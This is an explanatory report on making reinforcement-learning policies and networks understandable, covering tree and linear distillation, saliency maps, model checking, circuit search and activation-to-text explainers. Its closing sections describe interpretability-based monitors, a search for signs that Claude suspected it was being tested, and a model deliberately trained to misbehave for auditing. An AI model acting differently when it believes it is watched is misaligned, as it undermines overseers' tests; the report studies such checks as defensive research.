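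Poupart and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that explanations made after training can create illusions and often have little predictive power. They add that no one has a correct explanation to compare them with. They call for tests in situations unlike the agent's training, where an operator would most need a warning.

If a few dozen weights are enough for the task, building a readable policy gives much stronger guarantees than reading features does. For a large robot policy, a worrying feature that has passed a steering test can give an operator good reason to stop the robot, but the absence of worrying features is much weaker evidence that the robot can safely continue.

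## Explaining the behaviour without opening the network

A person can also study an agent without reading anything inside it, by running its policy network and recording which action it chooses in as many states as they like. For a lander policy, this record has the same form whether the network has 1,408 weights or 80 million. Complicated behaviour is still hard to explain, but a larger network adds only computing time.

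Distillation uses the recordings to train a simpler model to copy the network, so that a person can read the copy. Other methods mark the parts of the screen that affect the agent's choice, or show a few well-chosen moments of play.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

The best-known distillation method for policies is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted policies that software could prove safe, so they chose decision trees, which are much easier to check than networks.

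The simplest approach would be to record the network as it plays and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. But a good network rarely gets into trouble, so the recording contains few examples of how to get out of it. When the tree makes a small mistake, it can reach a state unlike any in the recording and make a bigger one. An older method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) deals with this by letting the tree play and recording what the network would have done in the states that the tree reaches. VIPER also takes into account how costly each mistake would be:

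1. Let the network play several episodes, and record each state with the network's action.
2. Give each state a weight that reflects how much a wrong action there could cost.
3. Draw a new training set in which states with larger weights appear more often, and fit a tree to it.
4. Let the tree play, run the network on every state the tree reaches, and add the results to the record.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and keep the tree that does best in validation.

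The weight of a state is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return to expect if the network keeps control and min Q(s, a) is the return to expect after the worst available action. A Q-network supplies both numbers. For a network that outputs probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead of Q. VIPER therefore needs the network's outputs, but not its weights or activations.

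The paper uses an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor to show why it matters how much reward a mistake loses. A turn-off near the left end leads to the largest reward, and the right end holds a slightly smaller one. The network goes left and takes the turn-off. A copy that always goes left differs from the network only at the turn-off, but it earns nothing. A copy that always goes right earns nearly the full reward, even though it differs from the network almost everywhere. In a version with 30 steps, the paper's formulas give the first copy a fidelity of 97% and the second 3%.

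VIPER's weights favour the copy that goes right, but anyone who took that copy as an explanation of the network would be wrong about which way the network goes.

### A tree for the pole network

The pole-balancing network is small enough to show the procedure by hand. With only two actions, the weight of a state is the gap between their scores. Suppose the network visits four states in the first round:

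| Round | Tilt | Swing speed | Network's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | Right | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | Left | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Right | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | Left | 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | Left | 1.5 |

A tree with one test separates the first four states. It pushes left if the swing speed is at most −0.25 and right otherwise, ignoring the tilt. When this tree controls the cart, it eventually meets a pole that leans left without moving, and wrongly pushes right. The network would push left, so the program adds this state to the record as the last row.

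The five weights add up to 9.6. In the new training set, the state with weight 4.2 therefore makes up about 44% of the examples instead of 20%. The next tree is:

- If the tilt is at most 0.15, push left.
- Otherwise, if the swing speed is at most −0.25, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

This tree has five nodes (two tests and three actions) and matches the network on all five states, but it doesn't match everywhere. When the pole leans right, the network pushes right whenever 7 × tilt + 11 × swing speed is above zero. On a chart of tilt against speed, that border is a slanted line, but each test in the tree uses only one input, so it can only draw a horizontal or vertical line. With a tilt of 0.6 and a speed of −0.3, for example, the network pushes right and the tree pushes left. More rounds would add states near the border, and the tree would approximate the slanted line more closely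 with a staircase of small steps, but each step needs another test.

### From three nodes to almost ten thousand

The trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted vary greatly in size. The tasks include a toy version of Pong, which has one paddle and a wall instead of an opponent, and the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
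| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong, from positions and speeds | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

A person can read the whole pole-balancing tree at a glance. The Atari Pong tree has 384 tests, though no path through it is longer than 16. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always look up the rules behind an action in VIPER's trees, but that deep trees fail Lipton's test of simulatability.

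Some of the size comes from the method. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score in Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are still not the best possible compromise between size and performance. Some also comes from requiring a perfect score. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20 points out of 21, and gaining the last point took a tree six times as large.

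The half-cheetah tree would take longer to read than many networks. It has 4,878 tests and 4,879 endpoints, and each endpoint holds a force for each of six joints, for a total of about 34,000 numbers. An ordinary network for this robot with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 5,568 weights. Each number in the tree is easier to interpret, since it is a threshold on a named input or a force on a named joint, but nobody could keep the whole policy in mind.

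### Programs and linear formulas

Kohler and colleagues used the same kind of loop to make about 40,000 small copies of existing agents. Besides trees, they tried linear formulas, trees whose tests use weighted sums of the inputs, and very small neural networks. Their linear policy for MountainCar shows how much a person can learn from a good copy. A car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it can climb out, and the policy picks the action with the highest score:

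push left = 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575

do nothing = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × speed − 0.63

push right = −0.763 × position + 8.237 × speed + 0.054

When the car is at position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, and moving right at a speed of 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. When it is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. A reader can work out with a little algebra that, at this position, the policy pushes left when the car is moving left faster than about 0.009, and otherwise almost always pushes right. It pushes in the direction the car is already going, which builds momentum.

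On simple control tasks like this one, the copies almost always matched the original agents. On simulated robots and Atari games, the average copy did not, even though the Atari inputs were lists of object positions instead of pixels. No form of copy was best on every task; a small network best balanced return and readability in LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong. Some fairly readable copies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. Kohler and colleagues tried only small copies, so a larger tree might have succeeded on Seaquest.

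They also trained a model to predict, from properties of the task, how readable a good policy would be. The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of running time, which they used as a proxy for the effort of following one decision. This fits the idea that the effort of reading a policy depends on the task, but they did not test the size of the original network as a predictor.

VIPER and DAgger have to run the network on new states in every round. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, avoid this by fitting a linear policy to a fixed set of recordings. Their training rewards the copy both for matching the original's action probabilities and for choosing actions with a high advantage:

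A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage is how much better an action is than the original policy's usual behaviour. Using it helped most in a pendulum task with 100 possible actions, many of them equivalent, where it raised the average return and made results more consistent. In MountainCar, copying the probabilities was enough.

Dispoto and colleagues then copied a trading agent, and the copy's weights showed that it buys when the best buy orders are larger than the best sell orders and bets on a fall when they are smaller. A trader can judge this simple rule at once, and might point out that it is profitable in the experiment because trades there cost nothing. The original agent consisted of many decision trees instead of a neural network, but this made no difference because the method uses only the agent's outputs.

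### One formula for each region

A single linear formula is often too crude. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) divides the states into regions and fits a separate formula in each. Each state belongs to the region with the nearest reference point. The program adds a region where a formula's errors become too large, and merges neighbouring regions whose formulas are similar.

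In one of their two tests, an agent crosses a square with sides of length 1 to reach the corner at (0, 0). A pit covers the middle, from 0.4 to 0.6 in both directions. The copy they publish has 13 regions. Suppose the agent starts at (0.5, 0.65), just above the pit. The nearest reference point is (0.425, 0.568), and the formulas for its region give

horizontal action = −1.267x + 0.966y − 0.056 = −0.06

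vertical action = −0.281x − 0.967y − 0.702 = −1.47

Actions cannot go below −1, and an action of 1 moves the agent by 0.1. The agent therefore moves to about (0.49, 0.55) and falls into the pit.

Anyone with the table of formulas can find this fault with a calculator, but the fault is in the copy, and the original network rarely fell into the pit. The copies that Deproost and colleagues trained had an average return of 12.66, compared with 16.60 for the network. About 14% of the copies' runs had unusually low returns, averaging −8.04. The researchers suggest using more regions around the pit, which would also give a person more to read.

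In a version of MountainCar where the agent chooses how hard to push, copies averaged 93.53 and the network 93.48. The published copy has 32 regions and 160 numbers. The three formulas from Kohler and colleagues contain only nine numbers, but they are for a version with three fixed actions. Both of Deproost and colleagues' tasks have only two inputs. They warn that nearest points become unreliable with many inputs, and that people find it hard to see the boundaries between regions.

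### A readable tree of unnamed features

Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, made copies of agents that play Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner from the screen. A convolutional network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers. The program then calculates a Shapley value for each one, which measures its contribution to the agent's choice:

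φᵢ = sum over all groups C without i of [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

Here n is the number of inputs and v(C) is the policy's expected output when only the inputs in group C are known. With two inputs, the formula averages the effect of learning one input before the other and the effect of learning it after.

In the first pole example, the softmax gave "right" a probability of 79%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this probability would be 50% with neither input known, 80% with only the tilt known and 40% with only the swing speed known. Adding the tilt first raises the probability by 80 − 50 = 30 points, and adding it after the speed raises it by 79 − 40 = 39 points. The tilt's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 34.5 points. The speed's Shapley value is the average of 40 − 50 = −10 and 79 − 80 = −1, or −5.5 points. The two values add up to the 29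 points between 50% and 79%.

The program sorts the recorded states into as many clusters as there are actions, grouping states with similar Shapley values. For each pair of clusters, it finds a state about equally far from both centres, on the assumption that the agent is close to switching actions there. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gives 36 pairs, and Road Runner has 18, which gives 153. The program runs the agent on each of these states and fits a tree or formula to the outputs, so a copy of a Ms. Pac-Man agent is based on only 36 examples.

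Some of the resulting trees scored slightly higher than the agents they copied, but did not copy them faithfully. One tree for Road Runner outperformed its agent but matched it on only 54.7% of states. A logistic regression for Ms. Pac-Man played badly even though it matched its agent on 82.9% of states.

A reader can trace each decision in the trees without understanding the reasons for it. For example, one path leads to action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what these features represent. The tree covers only the last step from screen to action, because the convolutional network that produces the features remains unexplained.

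The researchers also ran a study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Over four trials, participants saw a moment from Ms. Pac-Man and one of the trees, and worked out the tree's action. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust. They conclude that the method preserves human comprehension, but their discussion of the results covers only rewards, features and fidelity. Even perfect accuracy would show only that trained people can follow a tree, because the correct answer was the tree's action, not the agent's.

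### When the copy and the network disagree

A copy can fail in rare states where the network does not. The toy Pong tree played perfectly in tests, but Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check every possible start and found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, so someone who read the tree as an explanation of the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network.

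The network could just as well have a fault that the tree lacks, and Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether it does. Even if a copy matches the network on 10,000 randomly chosen states, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 0.03% (the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a robot's network making ten decisions per second would disagree with its copy about 11 times an hour, and the disagreements could fall in the states that matter most.

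Running the copy instead of the network avoids this problem, as it does for pruned policies. Bastani and colleagues intended their trees to replace the network in this way. They repaired the toy Pong tree by adding one test that triggers a safer action, and the solver then proved that the new tree never loses. This proof is a much stronger result than any explanation of the original network, but the approach only works for tasks that a tree can handle.

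### Heat maps of the screen

For agents that play from pixels, researchers often lay saliency maps over the screen, so the viewer sees a picture whatever the size of the network. Some methods for making these maps use gradients or activations. Others only blur or cover part of the image and measure how much the output changes.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims about agents that researchers had drawn from such maps in 11 papers. In 40 of them, the researchers used the map to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim, that an agent had noticed a diver on the screen but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, would be hard to disprove with any observation.

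In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball bounce around behind it. Many people believe that the agents aim for the tunnel, and in one saliency map the tunnel is bright. Atrey and colleagues then tested this belief by shifting the bricks sideways and mirroring the whole scene. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not.

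The agent may still aim at some tunnels, but the map is not evidence that it does. One reason is that blurring pixels creates images that could never occur in the game, and the network's response to them may reveal little about normal play. Another is that the same pixels can belong to several concepts, so a bright patch doesn't show which one matters. Atrey and colleagues recommend using each map to make a prediction about the agent's behaviour, then testing that prediction by changing the game itself. They regard saliency maps as a useful source of hypotheses, a much smaller role than most of the papers gave them.

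### Fifteen seconds of play

Watching an agent takes no technical knowledge, but most of what it does is routine. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested summaries that show only important moments. They measured a state's importance by the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values. VIPER's similar weight uses the lowest Q-value instead of the second-highest, but they found the lowest uninformative in a game where the agent had hardly tried some actions.

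In one study, researchers trained three agents to play Pac-Man with different rewards: the normal score, points only for power pills, or the normal score with an extra penalty for being caught. From 10,000 recorded steps of each agent, a program picked five important and dissimilar moments and added the ten steps before and after each one. The clips cover about 1% of the recording and last around 15 seconds in total. Some participants watched these clips, while others saw randomly chosen moments. Half of each group also saw saliency maps on top of the game.

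Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people online to compare the agents in pairs and judge which one played better. The participants also chose the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, and the researchers gave or subtracted points for these choices.

| Clips | Correct comparisons out of 3 | Score for naming important objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 1.95 | 0.73 |
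| Important moments | 2.10 | 2.5 |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 2.13 | 2.55 |

People who saw random moments learned little about which agent was better, since guessing would give 1.5 correct comparisons. Well-chosen moments clearly helped people compare agents and name important objects. Saliency maps made no statistically significant difference to either task. There were weak signs that the maps helped people describe an agent's strategy in words, but most participants did not mention them when justifying their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention covered much of the screen, although it had not learned what was important.

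The study shows that a short, well-chosen summary can help ordinary people recognise an agent's goals. It did not test whether they could predict what the agent would do in a new situation. A summary is also limited to what happened during the recording, so it would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million steps.

### A map of the agent's strategy

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tried to show people a whole policy along with its risks. Their program groups similar states and draws each group as a node with a short English label. Arrows show which actions lead from one group to another and how often. Two extra networks, trained on the agent's recorded behaviour, estimate the future reward and the risk of breaking a safety rule, and each node shows both estimates.

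They tested this with 270 people and an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Participants watched the agent succeed normally, fail when an attacker interfered with its actions, and succeed despite the attacker when a safety mechanism was in place. The participants then answered questions about what the agent would do in a dangerous state, why it would do so and whether it would reach the goal. The table shows the share of correct answers.

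| Explanation | Agent under attack, unprotected | Agent with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk estimates for single states | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph without estimates | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph helped more than the estimates did. Adding the estimates to the graph improved answers by less than four percentage points for protected agents and not at all for unprotected agents, the ones an overseer most needs to understand. Every participant had some kind of explanation as well as the videos, so the study does not show how well people would have done with the videos alone.

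The graphs were not very faithful either. They predicted the agent's action correctly on 63.4% of steps in normal conditions, 42.8% under attack and only 32% to 34% with a safety mechanism. The graph also summarises recorded behaviour, so it cannot show what the agent would do in a situation that never came up. Someone has to search for those situations, and a program can try far more of them than a person can.

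## Letting software test the network in place of a reader

For some tasks, a program can work through every situation the agent could get into and calculate exactly how often the agent fails. Other programs search a network for the connections behind one behaviour, or translate its activity into sentences. A person reads only the software's results, not the weights or neurons themselves, and so needs a way to judge whether those results are right.

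### Checking every reachable state

Model checking is a family of techniques for proving how a system will behave. VERINTER, which Dennis Gross and Helge Spieker introduced in 2024 in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, uses it to measure how much an agent's safety depends on particular weights. The program needs a trained network, a model of the environment that gives the probability of every outcome, and a safety measure, such as the chance of a collision. It then works in five steps:

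1. Start from the first state and ask the network for its action.
2. Add every state that this action could lead to, along with its probability.
3. Repeat this for each new state until no more appear.
4. Compute the safety measure, m, for the resulting map of states.
5. Set some weights to zero, build the map again and compute the new value, m̂.

Suppose an agent has to cross a road, and it starts with a car nearby. While the car is near, the network waits, and at each step there is a 50% chance that the car moves away. Once the car is far off, the network crosses, and it succeeds 90% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) The chances of a safe crossing are then

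p(far) = 0.9

p(near) = 0.5 × p(far) + 0.5 × p(near)

The solution is p(near) = 0.9, so m is 0.9. Suppose that without the input for the car's position, the agent crosses at once, and that crossing in front of a near car succeeds 20% of the time. Then m̂ is 0.2, and the difference of 0.7 measures how much the agent's safety depends on that input. A real task has many more equations, which a model checker called Storm solves.

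The largest change in the published experiments came from a task called Avoidance. The trained agent avoided collisions with a probability of 0.68. When the researchers cut every weight leading out of the input x, presumably the agent's horizontal position, the probability fell to 0.25. In other words, the risk of a collision rose from 32% to 75%. They ran the same test once in each of five environments:

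| Environment | Safety measure | Input removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Completes two jobs | Passenger's x-coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | Crosses the road | px₀ | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Crazy Climber | No fall | px₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Avoidance | No collision | x | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stock Market | No bankruptcy | Selling price | 1 | 1 |

(The zeros for Crazy Climber are probably the chance of a fall, since the researchers write that this agent avoids falling.)

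A person can read this table without knowing how many weights the networks have, which the researchers don't report. The "before" values describe the original network, whereas a proof about a decision tree copied from a network applies only to the tree.

The "after" values need careful interpretation because cutting every weight from an input has the same effect as fixing that input at zero. If x is a position, the pruned Avoidance agent acts as though it were always at position zero, so some of the extra collisions may come from false information rather than missing information. An unchanged value also doesn't prove that the network ignores an input, because another input may have compensated for its loss.

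Each pruned version of a network also needs its own check, because safety doesn't decline steadily as the network loses weights. In the taxi task, the full network completed two jobs every time. The chance of completing both rose slightly when about 42% of the first layer's connections were gone, so it must have fallen at some lighter level of pruning and then partly recovered.

### Neurons that are active together

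*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) used the model checker to choose which states to study. The checker returns the states relevant to a safety property, such as "the taxi completes two jobs". A program then runs the network on these states and calculates how strongly the activations of each pair of neurons correlate. This produces a co-activation graph, in which the nodes are neurons and the weight of each link is the correlation W between the two neurons it connects.

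PageRank, a method originally designed for ranking web pages, then scores the neurons:

PR(i) = (1 − d) / N + d × sum over neighbours j of [W_ij × PR(j) / D(j)]

N is the number of neurons, D(j) is the total weight of neuron j's links, and d is usually 0.85. A neuron scores highly if it correlates strongly with other high-scoring neurons. For example, if neuron A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, and B and C have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, A scores 0.46 and B and C score 0.27 each.

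These scores mostly reflect a neuron's total correlation with the others. They don't measure its effect on the agent's actions, so Gross and Spieker tested the ranking by pruning. For two taxi jobs, the highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. Cutting them lowered the chance of completing both jobs from 1 to 0.25. For one job, the top inputs were the fuel level, the destination's x-coordinate and the number of jobs completed. Cutting them lowered the chance of completing the job to zero. Gross and Spieker did not report cutting low-ranked inputs, so it is unclear how much better the ranking is than a random choice.

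The 0.25 probably arises because the taxi takes every passenger to the same place, which is right one time in four. The paper's explanation is that the taxi picks one of four destinations at random, but the network always chooses the same action in the same state. The model checker gives the exact probability, but a person still has to work out the reason for it.

The method also found groups of neurons, which overlapped by about 97% between one job and two. This suggests that the network uses the same neurons for both jobs, so a person can't point to a separate part that handles the second.

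The larger test used the cleaning-robot network, which has four hidden layers of 512 neurons and 786,432 weights between those layers. The program had to compare about 2.1 million pairs of hidden neurons, but a person has to read only a ranking of the five inputs: two kinds of dirt, the battery level, how slippery the floor is and whether the room is blocked. The ranking was the same for both properties tested, so it did not help distinguish them. The safety figures were more informative, showing that the robot ran out of energy with a probability of 0.6 and made a wrong room switch with a probability of 0.02.

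### A new limit: the number of states

The number of relevant states grew from 12 for one taxi job to 206 for two, because after the first job the next passenger can appear in any of several places and want to go to any of several others. The program has to follow every combination. Gross and Spieker name the number of states and transitions as the main limit of both methods.

The lander from the first section shows how quickly this number can grow. Six of its eight inputs vary continuously, so the model has to round them to a fixed set of levels. With 10 levels for each of these inputs and two values for each leg sensor, there are 4 million possible states. With 100 levels, there are 4 trillion. The agent would reach only some of these states. Coarser rounding reduces the number, but it can hide the small differences that decide whether a landing is safe.

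A larger network takes longer to run on each state, but it doesn't add possible states. Model checking can therefore cover a very large network if its world is small and well described, but in a complicated world it can't cover even a tiny one. It cannot yet handle a robot that works from camera images, because nobody can write down the probability of every image the robot might see next. Gross and Spieker point out that co-activation graphs can also use states recorded during ordinary runs, but this loses the guarantee that every relevant state is included.

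### Searching for a circuit

Another kind of program searches the network for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces one behaviour. Researchers developed this approach mainly for language models. They choose a behaviour, such as continuing "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and decide how to measure it. The program then tries removing connections and keeps those whose removal changes the measurement by more than a threshold.

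To remove a connection, the program usually replaces its signal with the one from a contrasting input. In the first pole example, pushing right scores 0.7 and pushing left scores −0.6, a gap of 1.3. In the second example, h₁ is zero. If the program gives the connection from h₁ to "left" its value from the second example, the score for left rises to 0.2 and the gap shrinks to 0.5. The gap also shrinks to 0.5 if the program changes only the connection from h₁ to "right" in this way.

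Each change is 0.8, so a threshold of 1 removes both connections. The gap is then −0.3, and the cart goes the wrong way. A threshold of 0.5 removes nothing, because replacing any one of the eight connections changes the gap by at least 0.6. The threshold affects both the size of the circuit and whether it works, so the finished circuit needs its own test.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses this score for it:

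f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and KL_cut is the same measure with every connection removed. If KL is 0.2 and KL_cut is 2, then f is 0.9, compared with 1 for a perfect circuit.

### Training an agent to do the search

Khadka studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. It has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 other layers, with about 32,000 connections between these components. ACDC, a 2023 method by Conmy and colleagues, tests the connections one at a time and starts again for each behaviour. Khadka instead trained a reinforcement-learning agent to do this search for many behaviours.

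A faster method first estimates the importance of every connection and keeps the 3,000 most important. At each step, the agent can then remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, remove all of one component's outgoing connections, or stop. It earns reward for making the circuit smaller and loses much more if f falls below a target. The table shows how the two methods did on five of the ten behaviours in Khadka's comparison. A run is one calculation by the language model.

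| Behaviour | ACDC connections | ACDC f | ACDC runs | MechRL connections | MechRL f | MechRL runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a pronoun to match a name | 67 | 0.94 | 4,155 | 390 | 0.99 | 2,422 |
| Giving an end year later than the start year | 84 | 0.94 | 4,383 | 464 | 0.98 | 2,529 |
| Naming the person who receives an object | 211 | 0.90 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 0.96 | 2,528 |
| Completing a function's documentation | 502 | 0.94 | 19,940 | 725 | 0.89 | 2,448 |
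| Naming a country's capital | 113 | 0.72 | 5,171 | 650 | 0.89 | 2,364 |

ACDC found smaller circuits, but they were less faithful in four of these five cases. MechRL used fewer runs per search, not counting about 600,000 runs to train the agent and about 40,000 more to adapt it to each new behaviour. Khadka accepts that the method saves no computing overall. The main result is that an agent trained on twelve behaviours could find circuits for seven others without further training, though these circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections.

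The search agent is itself a neural network that nobody has read, but researchers can test the circuits it finds without knowing how it chose them. When Khadka removed the circuits for the seven new behaviours from the full model, f fell to about zero. Random circuits of the same size also scored zero. For six of those behaviours, people had already identified important components by hand, and MechRL's circuits contained most or all of them.

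### From words to actions

These searches would need several changes before they could explain ordinary policy networks. A fully connected policy has no attention heads, so the obvious components are single neurons and the connections are single weights. The robot arm's network has 131,072 weights between its hidden layers, about four times the number of connections in Khadka's graph. Using groups of neurons as components would shorten the search, but each group would then need explaining.

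The contrasting inputs are also harder to make for a robot than for text. Swapping two names in a sentence gives another ordinary sentence, but for a robot, someone has to find two states that could both occur and that differ in one relevant way, such as the position of an obstacle.

The score for a policy would also have to cover whole episodes. The language-model tests score a single prediction, but a robot's action changes what it sees next. A tiny error can end in total failure, as the experiments with copied activations in OpenVLA showed. If each of 2,500 tests needed one episode of 520 steps, the search for a circuit would take 1.3 million runs of the policy, and a single episode per test would still be a very noisy measure.

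Even then, the circuit might be too large to read. A person could study 67 connections, but 1,123 would take more than two working days at one minute each. Each connection in GPT-2 also carries many numbers between components that contain thousands of weights. Khadka automates only the search and leaves people to explain each component. Some behaviours don't have a small circuit. Khadka left out one well-studied behaviour, repeating an earlier pattern in a text, because a faithful circuit required a starting set of about 16,000 connections.

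### Translating activity into sentences

A program can also describe a network's activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to do this for Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. One model turns an activation vector h into a written description z. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the squared error

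L = ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with sentences instead of a list of features. Anthropic explains that nobody can check a description directly against what an activation means, so a description counts as good in training if the second model can rebuild the activation from it. The rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The descriptions have helped people find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker. So the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

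But many individual statements in the descriptions are false. One description for a text about Korean historical records included a source that does not appear in the text. Broad themes were right more often than details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring words were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed about the same as training improved the rebuilt vectors, so a better reconstruction score does not mean a more truthful description. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be useful for checking single statements.

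The method would be hard to use on a small policy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both models as copies of the language model they were studying, and a copy of a lander network could not produce text. A vision-language-action policy is a better candidate because it contains a language model, but the descriptions would have to cover movements and scenes as well as text.

### Checking the automated explainer

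Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, rather than concentrating on complete explanations of how networks work, which have proved difficult. Translating network activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but the need for them is growing because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

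In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of the earlier difficulty. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron in a language model contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If policy networks are similar, more of their weights may have a describable use than earlier estimates suggested. Scale is still a problem, because a person or a program has to describe all those neurons.

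An automatic description can fit the inputs that activate a neuron and still leave out what the neuron does to the output. Shone and Dunlap also give the example of a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely, both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

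*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, says it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. People can check some explainers better than others. With model checking, they need to check the safety property and the model of the environment, both of which they can write in a readable form. For a circuit, they can rerun the tests with the circuit removed and with random circuits. They have no equally direct way to test a sentence about what a network believes.

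Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. There were too many descriptions to read, so another language model graded them. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with that model 97% of the time. This shows that the model graded the descriptions much as a person would, but not that the descriptions were true. So the researchers also made the test scenarios more realistic, and the signs of suspicion became less frequent, as expected.

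A firmer check used a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave in an earlier study, so the cause of its misbehaviour was already known. Automated investigators found that cause more often when they had the descriptions. An engineer could test an explainer for robot policies the same way, by training a policy to ignore obstacles of one colour and counting how often people using the explainer find the fault. Including some policies with no planted fault would show how often the explainer raises a false alarm.
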